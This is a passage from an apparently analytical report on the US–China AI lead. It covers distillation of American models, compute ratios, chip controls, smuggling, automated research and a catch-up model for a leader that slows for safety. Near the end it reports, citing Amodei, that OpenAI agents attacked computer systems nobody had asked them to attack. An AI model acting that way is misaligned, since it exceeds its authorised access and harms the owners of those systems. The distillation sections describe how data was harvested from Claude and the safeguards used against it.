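*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". Several leading Chinese laboratories also deny that distillation explains their progress. In Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the April memo came just as Congress was advancing a package of export controls.

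The Chinese officials were right that distillation is a standard technique. It is not illegal, and American companies use it too. The American complaint is about secrecy, scale, and companies that copy a rival's product to compete with it.

Anthropic's records are the best evidence that large-scale distillation took place, though outsiders can't inspect them and Anthropic is lobbying Congress to outlaw the practice. Other evidence is weaker. Chinese models resemble American ones in measurable ways and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. A model could learn those names without distillation, from chatbot text that people have posted online, though the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats the misidentification as a sign that copying was critical to DeepSeek's success.

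Message counts also don't measure how much the copying helped. MiniMax made about four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, yet the strongest Chinese models of the next five months came from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Those companies may have gone undetected for longer or asked better questions.

### Is distillation worth six and a half months?

The most widely quoted estimate, from the Institute for Progress, puts China about 6.5 months behind, close to what Epoch AI measures. ChinaTalk describes how the think tank reached it. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on past gains from compute, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The think tank then used the limited evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1, to estimate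 that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months.

Suppose that each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months, and

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute advantage)

Distillation that recovers 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, or a fourfold increase. This matches 80,000 Hours, which compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

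The result depends heavily on the size of the compute advantage, which is uncertain. Epoch AI uses a ten-fold gap, as does IFP in a different report. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes a five-fold gap between the two countries as a whole. The table varies only the compute advantage, keeping the rate at 3.25 months per doubling and China's lag at 6.5 months.

| Compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Months left for distillation to explain |
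|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 |
| 10-fold | 10.8 months | 4.3 |
| 5-fold | 7.5 months | 1 |

The rate could also be too high. The AI Futures Project expects China to be three to six months behind with a five-fold compute disadvantage, or 1.3 to 2.6 months per doubling. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would produce a lead of only five to ten months. The comparison is imperfect because the group is forecasting the actual lag, which presumably includes the benefits of some copying. But at the low end of that range, compute alone would account for nearly all of China's lag, leaving nothing for distillation to explain.

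The Institute for Progress's sum also seems to leave no room for cheap data, hiring and Chinese inventions, because subtracting 6.5 months for distillation from a 13-month compute lead gives almost exactly the measured lag. If those channels do contribute, either distillation is worth less than 6.5 months or the compute advantage is worth more than 13. ChinaTalk leans towards the second explanation and suspects that drafting as a whole is worth a little more than 6.5 months. But it also adds two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models. If China is really nine months behind, and compute alone would put it 13 months behind, all the channels together recover only four months.

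DeepSeek's experiments also don't settle how much compute distillation saves. Epoch AI found that training Qwen on R1's outputs reduced the compute needed several-fold on the hard science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test. An estimate based on mathematics would greatly overstate the saving for general ability. Epoch's best guess across many subjects is a several-fold saving, though probably less than ten-fold. A four-fold saving fits that range, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both estimates draw on the same R1 experiments.

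Other published figures run from about three months to seven. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. IFP's other report puts the effect at about seven months, but takes that figure from an unnamed source in the American industry, which has an interest in a high number. Distillation seems to have saved Chinese companies a few months, and six and a half months is towards the top of the range.

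### The case that China's progress is its own

Even a few months may overstate how much distillation helps a follower. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, a company that also distils other models, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point. The big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Chinese laboratories have to do that work themselves. In Beren's view, they distil because it is far cheaper than paying human experts to write examples, and China has plenty of experts who could write them if necessary.

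Epoch AI agrees that distillation isn't enough by itself and that a company also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning. The disagreement is about how much of that work distillation saves. DeepSeek's small models show that a model can acquire much of a stronger model's mathematical ability by imitating it. It is less clear whether imitation works as well for long programming tasks, which the recent campaigns targeted. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) sensibly asks policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions.

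Chinese companies have also made real advances, especially in doing more with fewer chips. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. Alibaba and Moonshot have adapted models to work with four-bit numbers, which makes them cheaper to run, though some research finds that extreme versions of this harm performance. American companies do similar work, but according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, it is more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

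R1 is the most striking example. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. DeepSeek needed less computation partly because OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked. A US House committee also judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models to make R1. No one outside DeepSeek can say how much of the tenfold difference came from the company's own inventions.

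There is little reason to expect Chinese companies to keep inventing faster than American ones. Most of an AI laboratory's compute goes on experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. Companies with plenty of compute developed both reasoning models and the modern form of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Some inventions also save more compute at large scale, which favours the companies that train the largest models. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so its rivals can use them too. An efficiency gain that American companies adopt a few months later makes AI cheaper for everyone but has little lasting effect on the lag.

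Some Chinese executives worry about their dependence on American models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling any outside company's models. One reported reason was to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another, paraphrasing Zhang as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had warned in July 2024 that without more originality "China will forever be a follower".

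Distillation can make a follower's lag very short, but the follower has less to learn from the leader's model once its own is as good. To take the lead, a Chinese company would need more compute or better ideas of its own.

### What the leader could cut off

American companies have more control over distillation than over any other major channel, and they tightened that control in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both hide their models' full reasoning, and they now look harder for customers who are harvesting data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the amount of data collected by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, so these reductions may not last.

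Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of text from Claude (a token is a word or part of one), while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Cutting MiniMax's total by 90 per cent would still leave more than twice that amount, but cutting it by 99 per cent would leave only 1 billion tokens, which is too few. Matching a newer and more capable model probably takes more data than R1 did, so a smaller cut might still hurt.

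Prevention also costs money. Anthropic may give up 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, and a competitor could refuse to do the same. IFP therefore wants common minimum safeguards, and legal protection for companies that share information about suspicious customers. No company can hide everything in any case, because customers have to see the answers and code they pay for.

Even if the measures worked perfectly, China's lag would grow by at most a month each month, and Chinese companies would keep the data they already have. They could also replace some of what they lost with examples from human experts and more reinforcement learning of their own, though this would cost more. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that DeepSeek was struggling with the hidden reasoning, but it is too early to see the full effect in test scores.

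Ending distillation would not be enough to create a two-year lead, even on the most favourable published figures. IFP puts the current lead at eight months and estimates that ending distillation would add about seven, for a total of 15. Its best case of over two years would need another nine months or more from much tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* likewise expects a lead of years only if Washington restricts access to chips and chipmaking tools as well as models.

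Better security could reduce the risk of theft at a cost that is modest by the industry's standards. IFP cites an estimate from the research organisation RAND that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $277 million to $345 million at full scale. Such security would protect the existing lead but not lengthen it. American companies could also pay suppliers to keep new data and practice environments exclusive for longer, though each deal would raise their own costs.

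The United States can do much less about the rest. Selling a product shows that it can be built, and Chinese researchers would keep publishing and building on each other's open models even if every American safeguard held. Cutting them off might even push them to develop the skills that copying has let them neglect. ByteDance is an early test. If it obeys Zhang's ban and its models still keep pace with those of its Chinese rivals, distillation probably helped less than American companies believe.

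## How chips and automated research could change the lead

The case for negotiating while ahead depends on the American lead shrinking. Copying tends to shrink it, but America's growing advantage in compute tends to widen it. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* gives the same data by year. America received 60 to 63 per cent of new computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

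Compute can keep a country ahead even while its inventions spread. Better chips and algorithms make any given level of AI ability cheaper to reach each year, so more developers reach it, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. The same savings let the biggest spenders train better models, which they call the performance effect. The company with the most compute can therefore keep its lead by reaching each new capability first, even if others match it some months later.

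China's strongest alternative is electricity, of which it generates about twice as much as the United States. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) counts energy as a growing Chinese advantage. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but can't replace the advanced chips and memory the country lacks. Electricity would matter more if American companies ended up with chips they couldn't power.

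### What the compute ratios count

Published estimates of the American advantage range from about 7 to 1 to 50 to 1, largely because they count different things. Epoch's shares give a ratio of about 7 to 1 and are based on where chips are, so a chip in Malaysia doesn't count as Chinese even if a Chinese company rents it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, puts the national advantage at 9 to 1. The Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to 1 covers only the top AI laboratories, including the compute that the Chinese ones rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the highest ratio, 50 to 1, which compares how much computing power the two countries make. China has far more computing power than it makes, because much of it comes from foreign chips.

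A national total also includes many chips that have nothing to do with frontier models. The top laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the United States has nine times China's compute and its top laboratories have 16 times as much as their Chinese rivals, the American laboratories' share of national compute must be about 1.8 times the Chinese laboratories' share. That is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

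The laboratory ratio is the better guide to who will build the best model, while the national ratio matters more for how much AI a country can run in its offices and armed forces.

### Where China gets its computing power

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese companies had access to chips totalling 2.8 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia chip from 2022. The total was about 14 per cent of the world's supply, and its 90 per cent range was 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, was nearly the same.

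| Source of China's compute | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |

About two-thirds of the total therefore depends on foreign chips, most of them American designs. Washington can thus do a good deal to raise or lower the ratio.

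**Legal sales.** The United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips in October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions for China that were barely weaker, and the government restricted those a year later. A much slower chip, the H20, stayed on sale until April 2025. The Trump administration then reversed course, announcing on 8 December 2025 that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China.

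The approval came in January 2026, but Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying, to protect the country's chip industry. Shipments were still stalled in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Chinese firms instead turned to graphics cards made for gaming and design, which fall just under the export limits. They bought more than a million for AI work in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours.

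While chips are scarce, selling them to China lowers the ratio of American to Chinese compute in two ways, by adding to China's compute and by leaving fewer chips for American buyers. CNAS (2026) found in May that chip production had begun to limit how fast anyone could build AI data centres, so a chip that goes to China is one that an American company probably wanted. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, sending half a unit to China instead of American buyers would lower the ratio from 9 to 5.7.

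The quality of a single Chinese model is a poor test of whether the controls work. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that controls have more effect on a country's whole AI industry than on individual training runs. A company short of chips can still reserve enough for its flagship model by leaving too few for its other work.

**Smuggling.** Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 is roughly a third of the country's compute. Some of the evidence comes from trade records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling estimates can change quickly. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of one American prosecution, over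 servers worth about $2.5 billion.

Enforcement can work. Malaysia started requiring export permits for AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict its supply, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent.

**Renting.** American law controls chip sales, but according to Epoch AI it generally allows Chinese customers to use chips in other countries. Tencent rents from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew their training data to Malaysia in suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

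In its April count, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs. However, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this route, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-May.

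**Chinese production.** Domestic production is the only source of chips that could eventually end China's dependence on American decisions. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total of 23 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

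Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China makes little of it, and American rules have banned its sale to China since December 2024. Epoch assumes Huawei will use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

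The analyst firm Futurum is more optimistic about China. Its *Escape Velocity* forecasts that China will stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI processors in 2027 or 2028, and for the newest memory in 2028. It cites Huawei's AI chip revenue, which rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Those sales show that Chinese customers will buy Huawei chips when they can't easily get Nvidia's. They are weak evidence that Huawei is catching up in output, since Nvidia has been growing too. Epoch's forecast is more convincing because it counts memory and factory capacity, but it would be wrong if China solved the memory problem early.

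### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic believes policy could turn the compute advantage into the kind of lead Trump says the United States already has. In its May paper, the company wrote that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028, when it expects AI to have begun transforming economies and the balance of power.

In the first of its two scenarios, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a major new model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and the United States has more leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster at home, sells cheap data centres and models abroad, and gains from AI-assisted hacking.

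For the first scenario to happen, the United States would have to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese access to restricted chips in foreign data centres and tighten controls on chipmaking machines and their maintenance. It would also have to curb distillation and promote American AI abroad. Anthropic warned that the chance to do this might not last long.

The company gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months. It cites a study's estimate that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At the 3.25 months per doubling implied by the Institute for Progress's estimate, an 11-fold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months if China copies nothing. The ratio between laboratories might well be higher than the national one, so a 12-month lead looks achievable. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of more than 160-fold, unless the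 rate at which compute turns into progress changed.

Anthropic also stands to gain from its proposals, which would weaken Chinese competitors that sell much cheaper models and leave more scarce chips for American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies using fear of China to pursue military contracts and lighter regulation, though it acknowledges that some of them sincerely believe the argument. China's chip shortage is real, and executives at Chinese laboratories complain about it themselves, but the 24-month figure has much less independent support.

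### Turning compute into research speed

Automated AI research is the development most likely to change the rate. Anthropic's argument also relies on it, claiming that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage" as models help build their successors.

Today a laboratory needs people to design experiments and write code, and chips to run the experiments. Buying ten times as many chips doesn't give it ten times as many good researchers. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, a laboratory with more chips could run more of those systems as well as more experiments.

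How soon this will happen is uncertain. In August 2026 IFP reported that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation of AI research by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, AI does over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. In one test on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers in a similar amount of time. It was less clear whether AI was speeding up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's tests showed faster growth since its Mythos models, but Epoch's showed no acceleration.

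Parrack estimates what a compute advantage would be worth. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. It would not do research 3.5 times as fast, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack's figure is about 1.9 times as fast, assuming that both sides' AI systems are equally capable. This is close to a square root:

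research speed advantage ≈ √(compute advantage), and √3.5 ≈ 1.9

Under this rule a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its speed. A leader could match the follower's speed with 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 29 per cent, of its compute.

The 3.5-fold figure is far below the Institute for Progress's 16-fold figure, partly because it compares one laboratory with another, while American compute is spread over several. For that alone to explain the gap, the United States would need more than four times as many leading laboratories as China, so the two estimates probably also differ in which companies or chips they count.

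A speed advantage of 1.9 would increase the lead quickly if nothing offset it. Suppose again that the leader has 100 points and the follower 93. The follower still gains one point a month, but the leader now gains 1.9. After a year the scores are 122.8 and 105, and the gap has grown from 7 points to 17.8. The leader passed 105 points during the third month, so the calendar lag has grown only from seven months to a little over nine. If the leader then stopped, the follower would need almost 18 months to catch up.

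### Why faster research might not widen the lead

That example leaves out copying, and a larger gap gives a follower more to copy. Suppose copying closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap then stops growing at 9 points, because copying adds 0.9 points a month, which equals the leader's advantage in research. Both sides are now gaining 1.9 points a month, so the follower is 4.7 months behind (9 ÷ 1.9), a shorter lag than before even though the capability gap has grown.

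American advances could also leak to Chinese laboratories faster. Anthropic says that these laboratories already use American models as tools in their own research, which gives them part of the American advantage. They are also automating research with their own models. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training, as CNAS noted in June. An American laboratory could keep its best research systems for itself, but it would lose sales and would still have to guard those systems against theft.

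Diminishing returns are another reason for doubt. Under the square-root rule, doubling a compute advantage from 3.5-fold to sevenfold would raise the speed advantage only from 1.9-fold to about 2.6-fold. Research may also get harder as the easier discoveries run out, and the leader would reach the hard problems first. IFP thinks full automation might do no more than keep AI improving at its current rate.

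A shortage of chips could have a similar effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which compute, rather than research labour, limits progress. Under that assumption, adding automated researchers achieves little without more chips for their experiments, so progress can't greatly outpace chip supply. The United States would still benefit from having more chips, but its lead wouldn't be self-reinforcing. The paper makes this assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the model, so the paper isn't evidence that chips will be the limit.

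Some techniques also give most of their benefit only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run four times as efficient. Automated researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would miss part of such a gain. Davidson thinks this would slow them only slightly.

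Parrack considers the objection that China could also pool its compute. If the United States had nine units split equally among four laboratories that kept their findings from one another, and China put its one unit into a single project, each American laboratory would have 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project but would be only 1.5 times as fast. Pooling would force companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek to share chips and secrets with their competitors, but Beijing is better placed than Washington to order that.

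### Would the best model decide the contest?

This report has so far assumed that the country with the best model has the lead that matters. JPMorganChase treats the American focus on the best models and the Chinese focus on wide use as competing bets on how to win. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the Chinese strategy "fast follow", in which China accepts a lag in chips and models for perhaps a decade while it builds its AI into robots, drones and weapons.

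Chinese models have found users, including in America. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, adds that American models can cost up to 30 times as much. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most, but its data also leave out companies that run Chinese models on their own machines. China's six leading AI firms still earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Low prices explain some of that gap, but it leaves Chinese companies with less money for chips.

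The evidence that America is slow to adopt AI is stronger than the evidence that China is faster. The Cipher Brief reports that the United States ranks 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in Singapore. It gives no figure for China. Qian argues that many claims about Chinese adoption describe the government's stated ambitions as if they were achievements. China's lead in factory robots is well documented, but it began before today's AI models.

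An American lead in models may bring little military benefit. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was turning prototypes into systems that people trust in operations. Many military AI systems also work only with an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) calls a frontier lead "essential but insufficient" and urges the US government to turn discoveries into security capabilities before they spread to rivals. Anthropic, however, thinks a government could deploy some new abilities within weeks, such as finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms. But swarms also require many drones, and China is better at mass production.

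Parrack makes the best argument that compute would decide this contest too. AI workers run on chips, so a country with nine times the compute can run about nine times as many AI workers, even if the two countries' models are equally good. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This assumes that the United States needs to match China's research compute only once. If four American laboratories each used half a unit, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

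This advantage is greatest for work done in data centres, such as programming, intelligence analysis and hacking. It is smaller for factory machines and weapons that run a small model on board. A country also has to want that many AI workers and know how to use them, and the American record on this is poor.

### When the lead grows, holds or disappears

Between 2023 and 2025 China's average lag stayed at about seven months, even though America's share of new compute rose. Chinese companies made up for their shortage of chips by copying, renting and inventing. If that balance continues, the lead should stay about as long as it is now. For it to shrink, something would have to change in China's favour, such as large chip sales or a faster way to copy.

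The American lead would grow only if automated research sped up American laboratories while China was still short of chips. By Epoch's forecast, that shortage will last until about 2030. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to come in 2027 and 2028, when Chinese chipmaking will still be behind. American laboratories would also need to keep their methods and best systems secret for longer than they do now, and Washington would need to restrict chip rentals as well as exports. Under these conditions, a lead of 12 months or more would be realistic.

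The lead could disappear without any Chinese breakthrough. If progress slowed for everyone, Chinese companies would reach the same level some months later, and extra American chips would mostly run more copies of models both countries had. Theft could end the lead in a day, though China would still have only about a ninth of the computing power.

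## How long a lead lasts if the leader runs, slows or stops

How long the American lead lasts depends partly on how fast the United States chooses to develop AI, because copying shrinks the lead and faster American research widens it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) combines both effects in a model simple enough to solve by hand. The question became practical in 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development for safety reasons and critics replied that China would overtake the United States.

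### Own research and copying

In Gan's model the follower improves in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Copying closes a fixed share, δ, of the capability gap, G. Together,

follower's progress per month = a + δG

Copying here means everything that passes from leader to follower, including published ideas, distilled outputs and stolen secrets. A follower far behind gains a lot from copying, but those gains shrink as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy. The gains from its own research don't shrink in this way.

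If the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + δG each month. After t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

where G₀ is the gap on the day of the halt. The follower draws level when G(t) reaches zero, which gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

Gan bases the numbers on AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts China four to eight months behind and estimates that it would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the lag is six months and one unit of capability is the progress the leader makes in that time, the leader's speed, v, is one-sixth of a unit a month, or 0.167. China is one unit behind and keeping pace, so a and δ must also add up to about 0.167. The values that also make the catch-up time 12 months are roughly δ = 0.132 and a = 0.034, which means that copying supplies about 80 per cent of China's progress.

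With those values, the formula shows why a six-month lag can take 12 months to close.

| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap (units) | Follower's speed (units a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.166 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.112 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.075 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.051 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.034 |

The follower slows down as it runs out of things to copy. In six months it closes more than two-thirds of the gap, whereas at its starting speed it would have caught up. By the end it relies almost entirely on its own research and moves at a fifth of its starting speed.

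### A leader that keeps moving

If the leader keeps going at speed v, the gap grows by v and shrinks by a + δG each month. It stops changing when the two are equal:

resting gap = (v − a) / δ

The gap moves towards this size whether it starts smaller or larger. At full speed the resting gap is about one unit, which is just the six-month lag used in the calculation, but the results at other speeds are less obvious.

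| Leader's speed | Resting gap (units) | Calendar lag | Catch-up time if the leader then halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 2.3 | 6.8 months | 17 months |
| Full | 1.0 | 6.0 months | 12 months |
| Half | 0.4 | 4.5 months | 7 months |
| A quarter | 0.06 | 1.4 months | 1.6 months |

A leader can run at half speed forever and stay ahead, because its follower makes most of its progress by copying and so eventually slows to half speed too. But slowing down reduces how long the leader could later halt and still stay ahead, from 12 months to about seven.

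The lead is safe only while the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in this case is about a fifth of full speed. Gan shows that if the leader moves more slowly than that, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader first reaches whatever finishing line matters. If the leader slowed to a tenth of full speed, the follower would pass it after about 16 months.

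Doubling the leader's speed more than doubles the capability gap but adds less than a month to the calendar lag, because the follower then has more to copy and speeds up too. At this rate of copying, the lag cannot settle above 1/δ, or 7.6 months, however fast the leader goes.

### If the lead were two years

The paper's simplified formula, with the same values for δ, a and v, can also be applied to the claim that the United States is two years ahead. Gan does not consider a lead that long, so this calculation is not in the paper. Two years of progress is four units.

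Even if the United States continued at full speed, the gap would fall to two units in about eight months. After two years it would be 1.1 units, or less than seven months of progress, and it would settle near one. Most of the lead would disappear because the amount China can copy each month is proportional to the size of the gap.

The formula probably exaggerates how quickly this would happen. In the formula, China starts out at more than three times the American speed, but a new training run takes months however much there is to copy. One rough check is the period after May 2024, when China's lag reached 14 months. The formula would have predicted a lag of about nine months by January 2025, but DeepSeek's R1 cut it to about four. That figure comes from a different study and was measured at the time of a major Chinese release, so it may be too low. Still, it gives no reason to think that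 a long lead would last longer than the formula predicts.

To hold a two-year lead at its present speed, the United States would have to cut the rate of copying by about three-quarters, from 0.132 to 0.033. Anthropic hopes its safeguards have reduced the data that distillers collect by more than that, but distillation is only one form of copying. The United States could instead advance 3.4 times as fast, which would keep the gap at four units but leave China only about seven months behind.

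If the United States halted with a two-year lead, China would catch up in about 21 months, only nine months later than if the lead were six months. But if the United States had first cut copying by three-quarters, a two-year lead would allow a halt of about four years.

Anyone who believes in the two-year lead therefore has to explain how it arose. If the lead is recent and China copies as readily as most American officials think, it should already be shrinking fast. If the lead is stable, China must be copying far less than they think.

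### How far to trust the inputs

These results depend on two judgements, the length of the lag and the year it takes to catch up, and the AI Futures Project published no calculation for either. Gan describes the resulting model as a scenario, not an estimate of what either country can do. The results are sensitive to modest changes in these inputs. If catching up takes 12 months, a four-month lag implies that copying supplies 94 per cent of China's progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58 per cent.

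Twelve months may well be too long. It requires Chinese research to run at only a fifth of the American speed when China has nothing to copy. Under Parrack's square-root rule for estimating research speed from compute, a follower that slow would have about 4 per cent of the leader's compute. Published estimates for the leading Chinese laboratories range from 6 to 29 per cent. The table keeps the lag at six months and changes only the speed of China's own research.

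| China's own research speed | Reason for the figure | Catch-up time after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the American speed | Fits a 12-month catch-up | 12 months |
| A quarter | 16-fold compute gap | 11 months |
| Just over half | 3.5-fold compute gap | 8 months |
| Equal | China copies nothing | 6 months |

Gan's full model gives a similar result, with a catch-up time of 7.6 months when copying supplies 41 per cent of the follower's progress. Research speed also depends on things other than compute, and Chinese laboratories may get less out of each chip because they have weaker AI models to help them. A catch-up time of eight to 12 months seems fair.

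The simplified formula also holds every speed constant. In the full model, research accelerates as chips accumulate and AI does more of the work. The follower then closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month, compared with about 13 per cent in the simplified formula. Neither version includes sudden events, such as the theft of a model.

### Spending the lead on safety

The idea that a leader could use its lead to be careful is older than the dispute of 2026. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argued that every month of lead would matter for safety, since rivals in a tight race would feel forced to abandon caution. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes companies that gather compute and power to gain time "to burn on alignment later", where alignment means making AI systems do what their developers intend.

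Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, roughly estimated that a leading company acting alone might have two to nine months available, the US government might secure one to three years, and strong international cooperation might allow ten years.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment.

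In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more. President Trump opposed calls to slow down at all, as Kumari reported in *AI slow down* (2026).

Amodei's limit is too strict in Gan's model. If the United States went at half speed for three years, it would end up 18 months behind where full speed would have taken it. That is three times its original six-month lead, yet it would still be ahead of China. Even if China's own research ran at just over half the American speed, as in the third row of the table above, China would need about three years to overtake. The limit does hold for a complete halt if "lead" means the catch-up time. If it means the calendar lag, the United States could halt for longer than the limit allows.

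This matters for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If critical capabilities are 18 months away at full speed, going at half speed would add another 18 months. On these inputs, the United States could slow down that much alone, but it would have less time to halt at the end, when the models would be most dangerous.

### Is a year or two enough?

The AI Futures Project thinks a much longer slowdown is necessary. It estimated in August that the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing alone, whereas international agreements could gain years or even decades. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) said that making the risk very small would take many years, and concluded that international coordination is probably required because the American lead is much shorter than that.

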